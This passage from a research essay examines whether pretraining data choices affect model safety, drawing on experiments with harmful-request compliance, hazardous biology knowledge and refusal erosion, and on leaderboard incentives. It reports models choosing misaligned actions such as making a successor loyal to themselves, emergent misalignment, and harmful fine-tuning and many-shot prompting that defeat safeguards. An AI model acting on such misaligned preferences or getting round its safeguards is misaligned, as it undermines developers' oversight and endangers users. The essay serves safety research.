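**One weighted score.** The team could rescale each column so that the best dataset gets 0 and the worst gets 1, then take a weighted average. If $x_{dj}$ is the result of dataset $d$ on target $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that target, the score is

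$$S_d = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{x_{dj} - \min_k x_{kj}}{\max_k x_{kj} - \min_k x_{kj}}$$

With equal weights, B wins narrowly at 0.44, followed by A at 0.47 and C at 0.50. But the team can make any of the three win by giving half the weight to the target it does best on and a quarter to each of the other two targets.

The result also depends on which other datasets are in the comparison. Suppose we add a dataset D with 20% toxic output, 40% hazardous knowledge and 25% compliance. D is worse than A in every column, so nobody would choose it. But it stretches the toxicity scale so much that the difference in toxicity between A and B almost disappears. A's score falls to 0.21 and B's stays at 0.44, so A now wins although none of its results have changed. Fixed scales would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how much toxic output is as bad as a given amount of hazardous knowledge.

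A single safety score is convenient for an automated search like the one in *Olmo 3*, and a developer with one known product may be able to justify how the score weights its components. But a public leaderboard is used by people with different products, and a single score would impose the same weights on all of them.

Publishing the three results in separate columns removes the need to weight them. Readers can still reject D, which is worse than A on every target, without deciding whether toxicity matters more than compliance. The columns alone don't determine the choice between A, B and C, but a developer of a children's chatbot and a publisher of open-weight models can each apply their own priorities.

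The drawback is that a developer can advertise the column in which its dataset does best. More columns also produce more differences by chance, so the largest gap will often be noise. Fixing the list of tests before the experiments and publishing all the results would limit both problems.

The team could instead set a limit for each target and choose the most capable dataset that meets all of them. If the limits are 5% for toxic output, 40% for hazardous knowledge and 35% for compliance, only B passes. If the team lowers the compliance limit to 25%, nothing passes, and if it then raises the limit for hazardous knowledge to 45%, only C does. Setting limits therefore requires value judgements too, but it prevents a very good result on one target from compensating for a dangerous result on another. That matters when the harms differ greatly in severity, as an insult and help with a pathogen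 do. Existing benchmarks offer little guidance on severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 they reviewed distinguished levels of severity, and just 14 of those justified the levels on a principled basis.

Absolute limits are also hard to set with small proxy models. A toxicity rate of 5% in a model with 400 million parameters is weak evidence of the rate in a finished chatbot. Even with 10,000 prompts, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, and variance between seeds adds to that. A more workable rule is to reject a new data recipe if a safety outcome is worse than under the current recipe by more than a stated amount. Reflection, for example, could add safety outcomes to the downstream evaluations that a change to Beam's data must not harm.

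Separate columns are the best of the three options for public comparisons of datasets, because they give the most information and require the least agreement. Relative thresholds suit a developer who must choose a dataset and knows what the model is for.

### Reporting results without agreeing on a target

Developers accept similar disagreement about capability, which is the best argument against using this disagreement as a reason to report nothing. The FineWeb team ran its ablations without a clear definition of "high quality", and the best filter sometimes depends on which of DCLM's three headline numbers is used. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked models so similarly that they may not measure separate abilities. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that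 many used contested or unclear definitions, and that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Developers still use capability benchmarks because imperfect measurements help them choose.

Ranking datasets by capability alone is also a value judgment, because it gives every safety target a weight of zero, which hardly anyone in these disputes would defend. Longpre and colleagues measured both toxic output and toxicity recognition, so people who disagree about which matters more can all use the results.

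There are good reasons not to rank datasets by a single safety column, since a poor measurement can do more harm than none. If a leaderboard had a column for the toxicity of base models, developers might compete to remove toxic text, which the 4chan experiment suggests could make some finished models harder to detoxify. Developers could also advertise results from a test that mostly tracks capability as evidence of safety. But a column labelled with the test, the training stage and the judge model would be much narrower than one labelled "safe", and a second column for toxicity after a standard round of post-training would show when a less toxic base model becomes a more toxic finished model.

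The lack of an agreed target therefore probably explains why there is no single safety ranking. But a team can publish a toxicity rate without persuading anyone that toxicity is the most important harm, so the lack of a target is a weak explanation for why there are no safety results at all.

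## Whether a capability ranking misses safety differences between datasets

Even with cheap safety tests and a clear target, a developer might see no reason to test pretraining data for safety if they believe that pretraining supplies knowledge and skill while post-training shapes behaviour. They would then choose data for capability and deal with safety afterwards. This approach is practical because post-training is short enough to repeat when a new problem turns up, whereas changing the pretraining data means training the whole model again. The 4chan experiment also supports it, because a developer who ranked the base models by toxicity would have picked the dataset that did worse after post-training.

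A developer loses nothing by leaving a safety outcome out of the ranking if any one of three claims is true of that outcome: datasets differ too little on it for the choice to matter, post-training removes whatever differences there are, or capability scores already put the safer dataset first. Testing these claims requires models that differ only in their data, with both capability and safety measured. Several groups have now trained such models.

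### How far apart the models start

The largest gaps come from experiments that deliberately changed the data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of FineWeb-Edu, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. They rated web documents for harm from 0 to 5 and built a series of datasets. One kept only the documents rated 0. The next added documents rated 1 to 3, after a language model rewrote them to explain their context and risks. They used documents rated 4 or 5 to create conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then articles on why such requests are wrong.

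The base models were tested on harmful requests rewritten as unfinished texts for them to continue. The standard model produced harmful completions 44% of the time, and the safety-pretrained model did so 11% of the time.

The gap was just as wide for text about AI itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from DCLM and 50 billion tokens of further text. One model saw ordinary data, and another saw data from which a word filter had removed most discussion of AI. Two more saw ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either badly or well. The test had 4,174 questions. In one, an AI system designing its successor must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each base model preferred the misaligned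 action:

| Training data | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results in the second column are suspect because Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents for each of those questions and may have taught the model the answers. The last column is better evidence, since they generated no documents for its questions and the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. Even so, picking one of two written options is very different from acting in the world, and models of this size can't do the agentic tasks that would make a more realistic test.

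Hazardous knowledge also depends strongly on the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size on a similar DCLM corpus, after removing the roughly 8% of documents that contained two or more terms from a list drawn from papers on dual-use biology. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology exam used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making bioweapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this exam, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a second version that scored each answer by likelihood without showing the options. On the second version, the filtered models scored at chance.

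Differences this large rule out the first premise for these outcomes, at least when someone sets out to create them.

### Which dataset a capability ranking would pick

Maini and colleagues report capability as an average over nine benchmarks. The safety figures in the table below were measured later, after post-training and further training on school mathematics. They give the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

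| Training data | Capability score | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.8% | 38.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 42.7% | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 43.5% | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | – | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 42.9% | 20.0% |

A developer ranking these datasets on capability would choose the one with rewritten documents. It scores 0.6 points higher than the last dataset, a gap that could easily be noise, but its model complies with harmful requests far more often than the last dataset's model does. The capability score also barely distinguishes the worst choice, since the unfiltered data and the documents rated 0 are only 0.1 points apart. Counting harmful documents would have been no better, because the dataset with the fewest produced the least safe model.

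In the experiment on text about AI, ranking the datasets by capability favors the wrong one for safety. After post-training, the model trained on ordinary data averaged 0.49 over seven benchmarks, the one trained without most text about AI averaged 0.48, and the one trained on documents about aligned AI averaged 0.45. About two thirds of that last drop came from ARC Easy and PIQA. Tice and colleagues suggest that any added text might lower such scores, because DCLM's developers had tuned the dataset on these same benchmarks. When they added the documents about aligned AI only near the end of training, the average was 0.47.

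O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on general benchmarks from filtering out dual-use biology, so a capability ranking would barely have separated the filtered data from the unfiltered. They excluded the four biology topics from their main MMLU score. A leaderboard that included those topics would, if anything, favor the dataset that teaches more virology. Capability also changed little in the 4chan experiment, where Li, Chen and colleagues measured 31.2% on MMLU with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20%.

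A capability ranking can also be right for one way of using a model and wrong for another. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they added the rewritten documents, refusals and moral education from *Safety Pretraining* to a run of 600 billion tokens. Until then, the model trained only on text rated safe. The capability averages were 37.2% when the material was added from the start, 36.7% when it was added after 20% of training, 35.6% after 60%, and 36.1% when it was never added.

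With ordinary sampling, the base models that received the additions after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the one that never received them was the least safe. The capability ranking places one of those two safest models last, below the least safe one. The group also inserted a warning tag into harmful training text and tried a search procedure that discards continuations likely to lead to the tag. With that procedure, the model that had the additions from the start was the safest, and it also had the highest capability score. An earlier start also meant more synthetic text, so the group doesn't claim that timing alone explains the results.

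Capability rankings also miss safety differences in image generation. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with 1.2 billion parameters on about 8 million images and varied the share that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. They generated 10,000 images from each model, 90% of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe images. The last column shows the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard quality score that compares generated images with real ones, where lower is better.

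| Unsafe training images | Unsafe output | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 27.9 |
| 5.0% | 25.5% | 28.0 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 |

The most contaminated dataset scores slightly higher on quality than the others. Friedrich and colleagues reasonably regard the quality differences as negligible, but a ranking based on quality alone would still put that dataset first. A second training seed reproduced the unsafe rates to within 0.4 percentage points, so the safety differences are much larger than the noise.

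Nearly all these experiments count against the third premise. Capability varied by less than one point across the datasets in *Safety Pretraining* and by about four points in *Alignment Pretraining*, while the safety outcomes varied by more than 20 points in both. The high correlations that Ren and colleagues found don't contradict this, since they were on BBQ and Winogender, which none of these experiments used.

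### What post-training removes and what it leaves

The second premise is the most plausible, and one result in *Safety Pretraining* seems to confirm it. After instruction tuning that included examples of refusal, the models complied with almost no harmful requests, whatever their pretraining data. Maini and colleagues describe the rates as near zero, though they also write that the standard model's rate later almost quadrupled, which would put its initial rate nearer 10%. A developer who tested the models only at this stage would conclude that the choice of data had made no difference.

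The difference reappeared when the group trained the models further on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems, after which compliance ranged from 20.0% to 43.8%. Companies often do this kind of training to adapt open models to their own tasks. A developer who keeps the weights private and controls all later training can retest after each round and repair the damage.

This protection is limited. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on the released models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. Putting many examples in the prompt also broke the filtered models' safeguards. The fine-tuning finding is compatible with the earlier result, because harmful fine-tuning is a harsher test than fine-tuning on school mathematics.

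Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran a more controlled test of the premise in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been partly trained, on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, text about how AI models should behave, safety text, mathematics or synthetic textbooks. The safety text consisted largely of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. They then gave all six copies the same supervised fine-tuning, which trained them to refuse, and the same round of DPO, which rewarded helpful answers and was unrelated to safety.

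After supervised fine-tuning, the FineWeb-Edu model refused about 90% of harmful requests and the safety-text model about 88%. DPO then wore the refusals away. If $R$ is the share of harmful requests a model refuses, Lu and colleagues define erosion as

$$E = R_{\text{after fine-tuning}} - R_{\text{after DPO}}$$

The FineWeb-Edu model's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points after DPO, while the safety-text model's rate started slightly lower but fell by only 24.0 points. Replacing DPO with reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task produced the same pattern, with losses of 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively. Both models learned the arithmetic equally well, so the safety-text model did not keep more of its refusals by learning less.

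The capability score would have favoured the FineWeb-Edu model, by 41.1% to 40.2%, and so would a refusal test after supervised fine-tuning. At that point, the safety difference between the models was only a tendency to react differently to further training, and no test of current behaviour detected it.

When Lu and colleagues gave two models the same DCLM and safety text in opposite orders, the model that saw the safety text last lost 34.8 points of refusal on one benchmark, compared with 50.7 for the model that saw it first. Their three seeds varied only the post-training, so the results don't show how much two runs of the same pretraining would differ.

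In *Alignment Pretraining*, two models received identical post-training and were then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. An advocate of the division of labour could reasonably reply that the safety examples in that post-training dealt with toxic and dangerous requests, not with deception or power-seeking. The experiment therefore shows only that post-training aimed at one problem did not fix another, and examples aimed at deception and power-seeking might have closed the gap.

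For hazardous knowledge, whether a capability ranking misses safety differences between datasets depends on who holds the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering pretraining data with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. The two did about equally well on ordinary tests. Circuit breaking also stopped a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering could not do.

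But further training on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' knowledge of dual-use biology did not increase. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on some 300 million tokens of dual-use biology, more than ten times what earlier post-training defences had withstood. A company that serves its model through its own website therefore has some justification for leaving this outcome to post-training, but a company that publishes the weights does not, because anyone can retrain the model.

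### Results that favour the division of labour

Post-training can also erode the benefit of clean data. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all their image models on a small collection of attractive pictures that four classifiers had all judged safe. Unsafe output rose in every model, and among those trained on about 8 million images it rose most in the cleanest, from 16.6% to 25.3%. The gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated shrank by about 30%, from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. The order of the models didn't change, so the original choice of data still mattered.

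Clean training data also failed to prevent much of the unsafe output. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that all four classifiers judged safe, the model produced unsafe output 13.6% of the time. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with one trained for safety lowered the rate for the cleanest model from 16.6% to 9.6%, a larger reduction than from the stricter filter. Every model produced unsafe images about 1% of the time when given harmless prompts, whatever its training data.

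Some results for language models support the same conclusion. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI did worst before post-training, but afterwards it chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary data. Training on documents about aligned AI also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to misbehave more widely. When Sam and colleagues attacked their models with strings of text optimised to make them comply, the timing of the safety data made no noticeable difference under ordinary sampling.

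The protection that Lu and colleagues found shrank from about 9 points to about half a point when they added the same 500 million tokens to a model that had already been trained on 4 trillion. The safety-text model also refused more harmless and borderline requests, and the two models differed at most weakly when a classifier was used to score the harm in their replies.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise scientific facts because those facts come from a small share of documents. They suggest it doesn't work for tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests because these don't depend on such facts, and a model may have to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both the biology results and the poor results of the dataset that kept only documents rated 0.

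### Ordinary filters and public datasets

Most of these experiments tested data designed to change a model's safety. A typical data ablation compares quality filters or ways of removing duplicates, which may affect safety much less. Lu and colleagues compared two standard public datasets by including FineWeb-Edu in the training of one of their six models and DCLM in that of another. DCLM protected refusals no better than FineWeb-Edu did. But each dataset made up only about 1% of its model's training, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on one or the other from the start.

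*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) comes closer to the design needed. It trained three model architectures on each of three datasets (FineWeb, SlimPajama and its own HC4), with 89 billion tokens per dataset, and tested the nine models for bias. This took only four H100s, so small groups can afford such comparisons.

For ordinary filters, then, the first premise remains open, although Longpre and colleagues found that a quality filter increased toxic output, which is a reason to doubt it. The second premise holds best when a developer who controls all later training measures refusals right after post-training. It fails for hazardous knowledge in models with published weights. The third premise has little support for any outcome in these experiments. None of the language models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and the effect of pretraining data on safety could grow or shrink in much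 larger models with more extensive post-training.

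## Who pays for safety measurement and who benefits

Most people who would benefit from knowing how safe a dataset is did not help build it. Other companies train models on public datasets such as FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, and those models reach users who have never heard of either dataset. If a dataset makes models more willing to help with harmful requests, these developers and users gain the most from a warning. But the dataset's creators have to do the testing, and a bad result counts against them.

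Dataset authors are rewarded mainly for capability, because a dataset attracts users and citations when models trained on it score well on capability tests. Reviewers probably reinforce this unintentionally. They want a new dataset compared with earlier ones on the same tests, and the earlier ones have capability scores but few safety scores. Reporting safety results would also give reviewers more to criticise.

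A leaderboard host is better placed, because it sets the rules for everyone and needs to build a test only once. But it also needs participants, and every extra requirement may put some off. In DCLM, Li and colleagues ask participants to disclose how far their datasets overlap with the test questions, although this earns them no points, and plan to check the highest-scoring entries themselves. The host has a strong interest in this because leaked test questions would make the whole ranking worthless, while a top entry that produced toxic models would do it much less damage.

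Developers of finished models capture more of the benefit of safety measurement, because they can lose customers if their chatbot is harmful. They therefore have a reason to test the chatbot, but less reason to test the pretraining data if they expect post-training to fix any problems. They can also keep the results of data ablations private, and publishing a safer data recipe would help their rivals. The public benefits from published results but has no say in which tests a team runs.

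### When a safety test pays for itself

A simple condition captures these incentives. A team that expects to publish whatever it finds will measure safety only if

$$s \cdot B > c + q \cdot L$$

where $B$ is the total benefit of the measurement to everyone, $s$ is the share of it that the team captures, $c$ is the cost of measuring, $q$ is the chance of a bad result, and $L$ is what the team loses by publishing one.

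In a hypothetical case, a safety evaluation of a new dataset is worth a total of $900,000 to the people it affects, and the team captures 4% of that, or $36,000. The evaluation costs $10,000, mostly in staff time. It also has a 40% chance of a bad result, which would cost the team $100,000 in lost users and funding, so the expected loss is $40,000. The team doesn't run the evaluation because its expected cost of $50,000 exceeds its $36,000 benefit, even though the total benefit is ninety times the $10,000 cost of the evaluation.

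Now suppose a leaderboard rule or a law requires every rival to report too. A bad result drives users away only if they can find a dataset that looks better. All the rivals look better when none of them reports, but if they all report and each has the same 40% chance of a bad result, only 60% of them will look better on average. If the loss shrinks in proportion, $L$ falls to $60,000 and the expected loss to $24,000.

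| Situation | Benefit to the team | Cost plus expected loss | Does the team measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival reports | $36,000 | $50,000 | No |
| No rival reports, but the test is free | $36,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Every rival must report | $36,000 | $34,000 | Yes |

With these numbers, a free test would not change the team's decision, but a common reporting rule would. The rule would also let a team with a good result win users from rivals with bad ones, a benefit the table omits. But it would not reduce every loss. A lawsuit costs as much whether or not rivals are also in trouble, and a run of bad results might turn users away from public datasets entirely.

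If a team can test in private and publish only good results, the expected loss from testing disappears. More teams will then run tests, but readers will see only the good results.

### When only one task earns a reward

The payoff condition covers the decision to measure safety in isolation, but in practice a team divides its time between safety and work that raises its score. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* for an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test.

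Suppose the worker puts effort $t_1$ into a measured task and $t_2$ into an unmeasured one, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. The employer pays a bonus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured output. The worker increases $t_1$ until a little more effort costs as much as the bonus pays. For the unmeasured task, which earns no bonus, the worker stops at the point where more effort would become a burden. If effort on one task makes the other more tiring, a larger bonus raises $t_1$ and lowers $t_2$. The best bonus for the employer is

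$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task, $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement. The subscripts on $C$ mark its second derivatives, and the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces.

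Without measurement noise, the formula's denominator is 1. Suppose an extra hour spent raising a capability score is worth 1 and displaces 0.6 hours of safety work. If safety work is also worth 1 an hour, the best bonus is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, well below the value of the capability work. If safety work is worth 2 an hour, the formula gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. A negative bonus is impractical when people can freely lower their own scores, so the best choice is no bonus.

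The result reverses when the tasks help each other. If an hour of capability work made safety work easier and so added 0.3 hours of it, the best bonus would rise to 1.3. In data ablations, capability work both helps safety work and competes with it for time. A capability contest can make safety tests easier to run, because a team that enters it has already trained comparable models and built an evaluation pipeline. But an engineer tuning a filter for a higher CORE score can't spend the same hours labelling replies or checking a judge model.

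Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. In their example, a building contractor's punctuality is easy to measure, but courtesy and attention to detail are not. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

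A leaderboard host could apply this by lowering the stakes of the capability score, for instance by publishing broad tiers instead of exact ranks and treating gaps smaller than the seed variance as ties. A team would then gain nothing by giving up some safety for half a point on CORE. This remedy costs almost nothing and needs no agreement on a safety target. But it assumes, as the contractor example does, that people will do some of the unrewarded work willingly. A team with no interest in safety would respond to lower stakes by doing less work overall. Weaker competition could also slow the progress in curation that a leaderboard is meant to encourage.

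The theory also supports giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A host could have a separate group with no ranking to protect run the safety tests on submitted datasets. Choosing the recipe is harder to divide, because a single filter affects both capability and safety.

### What researchers and developers report

Evidence suggests that machine learning researchers emphasize performance far more often than they discuss harm. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every quality it presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only two papers mentioned possible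 negative effects, and only one of those discussed them. The researchers chose these conferences partly because authors write their submissions to win over reviewers, so the papers show what authors think the field rewards.

This is useful as history, but the sample ends before today's data leaderboards existed. Highly cited papers may differ from ordinary ones, and the annotators agreed only moderately on which values a paper expressed. Most of the papers also dealt with methods far from any product, so a discussion of harm might have been speculative.

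More recently, Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers of finished models report results on capability benchmarks, while few report results on benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar concerns. According to AI News, a trade publication, most entries in the report's table of these latter benchmarks are empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of them. Developers with empty entries may still have tested for safety, since many use their own tests, but the missing results prevent buyers from comparing models. A dataset leaderboard without safety results has the same drawback.

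The most detailed study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources on seven subjects, including bias, sensitive content, privacy and environmental cost. A score of 0 meant that the source reported nothing on a subject, and 3 meant that it gave enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

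Part of that gap comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found the outside evaluations by searching for work on these seven subjects, so nearly all of those evaluations were bound to contain something relevant. The developers' low scores are informative even without the comparison. The trend over time is less clear. The average score for bias in release reports fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.23 two years later, then recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025. Each of those quarters included between 4 and 22 models.

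They also interviewed ten people who worked for developers, which gives some direct evidence of motive. One, at a for-profit company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." In terms of the payoff condition, the team then either captures more of the benefit or has no choice. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad, which corresponds to a high $L$. Developers had published such figures regularly until 2023, so lack of a method can't explain why many stopped.

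Developers covered sensitive content, such as hate speech, more consistently than any other subject. One interviewee said that corporate customers worry more about toxic output, which could damage their reputations, than about bias. Another thought that sensitive content was easier to define and measure. Both explanations may be right, but the scores cannot show how much each one matters.

Commercial pressure is unlikely to be the full explanation, because non-profit developers did no better than companies. Both averaged 0.56 in their release reports, compared with 0.77 for academic groups. One interviewee suggested that non-profits evaluate less because they have less money.

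### What competition does to a leaderboard

Developers put considerable effort into public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test many private variants on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of chat models, and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, luck alone would on average put the best score about two standard deviations above the typical one.

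Developers also benefited from access to data from the ranking. The study conservatively estimated that even limited extra data could raise performance on a related test set by up to 112% in relative terms. It concluded that developers were fitting their models to the ranking more than improving them in general.

Chatbot Arena ranks finished chat models, so its rankings are only indirect evidence about datasets. Dataset authors can also train models on many recipes and publish the best. An optional safety column could be abused in the same way, because a team could leave the entry blank when its score was bad.

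None of these studies documents a dataset team that measured safety, disliked the result and hid it. They document pressure on the developers of finished models and the habits of an earlier generation of researchers. The claim that the same pressure explains the missing safety scores in data ablations is an inference. Convention could produce the same omission even if nobody feared a bad result, because developers of a new dataset have to report the scores that were reported for earlier ones. Convention fits DCLM better than concealment does, since Li and colleagues observe that most work on data curation aims to improve performance, and they published toxicity and bias results for their finished model.

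If teams leave out safety results mainly because of habit and inconvenience, they should start reporting them once testing is easy, but if they fear bad results, they will report them only when their rivals do.

### Automated searches for better data

Companies and researchers have begun to hand data curation to AI agents, which makes the choice of score more important. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li et al., 2026) introduced a test called Curation-Bench. An agent inspects a pool of training examples, writes a program that selects some of them, and submits the selection. The system trains a fixed model on the selection and returns the scores, and the agent tries again. In the main task, agents chose 10,000 examples from 665,000 conversations, most of them about images, to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model.

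The agents did this well. Random selections averaged 31.9 over eight benchmarks, and the better of two published selection methods scored 33.3. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached an average best score of 33.7 in sessions of ten attempts. Average results kept improving when Kang and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts. The agents mostly adjusted details of an approach that already worked, but when the researchers required them to adapt a published method at each attempt, the best score rose to 34.9. Claude Code also beat the best existing filter in a small pretraining task for a model that matches images to captions.

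All eight benchmarks in the main task test capability or the tendency to make things up. In one session that the paper describes in full, the agent kept the five selections that beat its previous best score and discarded the other five. Its first selection dropped every conversation without an image. If those conversations had included examples of refusing harmful requests, the scores would not have shown the loss.

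The agents did have to meet one requirement outside the score. Before training, the system rejects any selection that overlaps too much with the test questions. A safety limit could be enforced the same way. Kang and colleagues warn that datasets chosen by agents may amplify biases or drop underrepresented examples, and recommend that a person or a program review them.

Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, applied the idea to pretraining text. Their agents wrote programs to select about 14 million documents from a pool of 553 million, and judged each program by training four models with 125 million parameters. One set of searches tried to lower the error in predicting held-out text, and another to raise CORE. The table shows how the best recipe from each did at that model size:

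| Selection | Prediction error (lower is better) | CORE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9484 | 10.4 |
| Best recipe for prediction error | 0.9475 | 10.4 |
| Best recipe for CORE | 0.9529 | 11.4 |

Each recipe did best on the score the agents had optimised it for and no better than random selection on the other. The recipe optimised for CORE made prediction error clearly worse. The differences in CORE are not statistically significant, and the conflict almost disappeared in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Still, if optimising one measure of capability can fail to improve another, there is little reason to expect a search to improve safety without measuring it. Meng and colleagues list this dependence on the chosen score as a limitation.

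A short calculation shows what happens to an outcome that the score leaves out. Suppose a search tries $n$ independent recipes and keeps the one with the highest capability score. Let $m_n$ be the average height of the best of $n$ scores, in standard deviations above the mean, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between capability and safety across the recipes. If both are normally distributed, the winner's expected safety, measured in standard deviations from the average recipe, is

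$$\rho \cdot m_n$$

If the correlation is zero, the winner is on average as safe as a randomly picked recipe, however long the search lasts. If the correlation is −0.3, the winner among 10 recipes is expected to be 0.46 standard deviations less safe than average, and the winner among 200 to be 0.82 standard deviations less safe. Real agents refine their earlier attempts, so their recipes are not independent and the effect may be smaller. A positive correlation would make the winner safer, but the developer would not know this without a safety test.

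A likelihood-scored safety test would add little compute to such a search, but the agents would also need information to help them act on the result. Meng and colleagues gave the agents the length, repetitiveness, topic, format and predictability of each document, and counts of factual and reasoning errors for some documents, but no rating of harm.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging every change to the data on both capability and safety, and not letting a gain on one measure offset an unacceptable loss on another. It is a position paper without new experiments, but it describes a case in which researchers measured both. Coalson and colleagues first tried to reduce toxicity by deleting the most influential half of the documents, which cut toxic output by 33% but made the model 21% worse at predicting text. They then penalised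 small clusters of words during training instead of removing whole documents. Toxic output fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models with up to 1 billion parameters, while fluency stayed within the limits set by the baselines.

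## Proposals for a cheap standard safety suite

A standard safety suite would let teams compare the safety of their datasets the way DCLM lets them compare capability. Nobody appears to have built or formally proposed such a suite for data ablations. But researchers have already developed most of the parts, usually for other purposes. These include low-compute bias tests for very small models, tests of whether a base model will continue a harmful text, and evaluations that check a model again after a short round of post-training.

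These tests suit different stages of a data project. Suppose a team trains 50 recipes at DCLM's smallest scale, 400M-1x, then trains the best ten again at 1B-1x and the best three at 7B-1x. By DCLM's published figures, this takes 14,800 H100 hours, or $37,000 at $2.50 an hour. Likelihood tests don't require a model to write fluent text, and they take little enough compute to run on all 50 recipes. The team could add tests of the text the models write for the best ten, and a fixed round of post-training for the best three.

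Counting the harmful documents in each dataset, without testing any models, would be cheaper still. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of invented drugs and symptoms. In this world, a text is harmful only if it starts from a bad outcome and names a drug that causes it. They removed all such texts, kept the descriptions of side effects, and trained a model with 135 million parameters. They then taught it to refuse harmful questions and trained it a little further on harmless ones. A scan of the pretraining data would have found no harmful text, yet the model still answered 43.2% of the harmful questions correctly, because it had learned to reverse the descriptions of side effects.

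### Likelihood tests for every run

The closest existing work to a cheap safety test for data ablations is on bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) studied models trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. Its main model is a relative of BERT, an older language model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The paper measured bias with two likelihood tests. CrowS-Pairs compares the probability of a stereotyped sentence with that of a version that contradicts the stereotype. StereoSet compares stereotyped and anti-stereotyped completions of a sentence, and adds an unrelated completion to check that the model understands the sentence. On both tests, a score of 50 means the model has no overall preference for or against stereotypes.

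Training one of these BabyLMs took about 30 GPU hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT. This saves bias researchers a lot of compute, but a run at DCLM's smallest scale takes about as long as training a BabyLM, so a team that already runs data ablations would gain little by switching. The design of the experiments is more useful to such a team.

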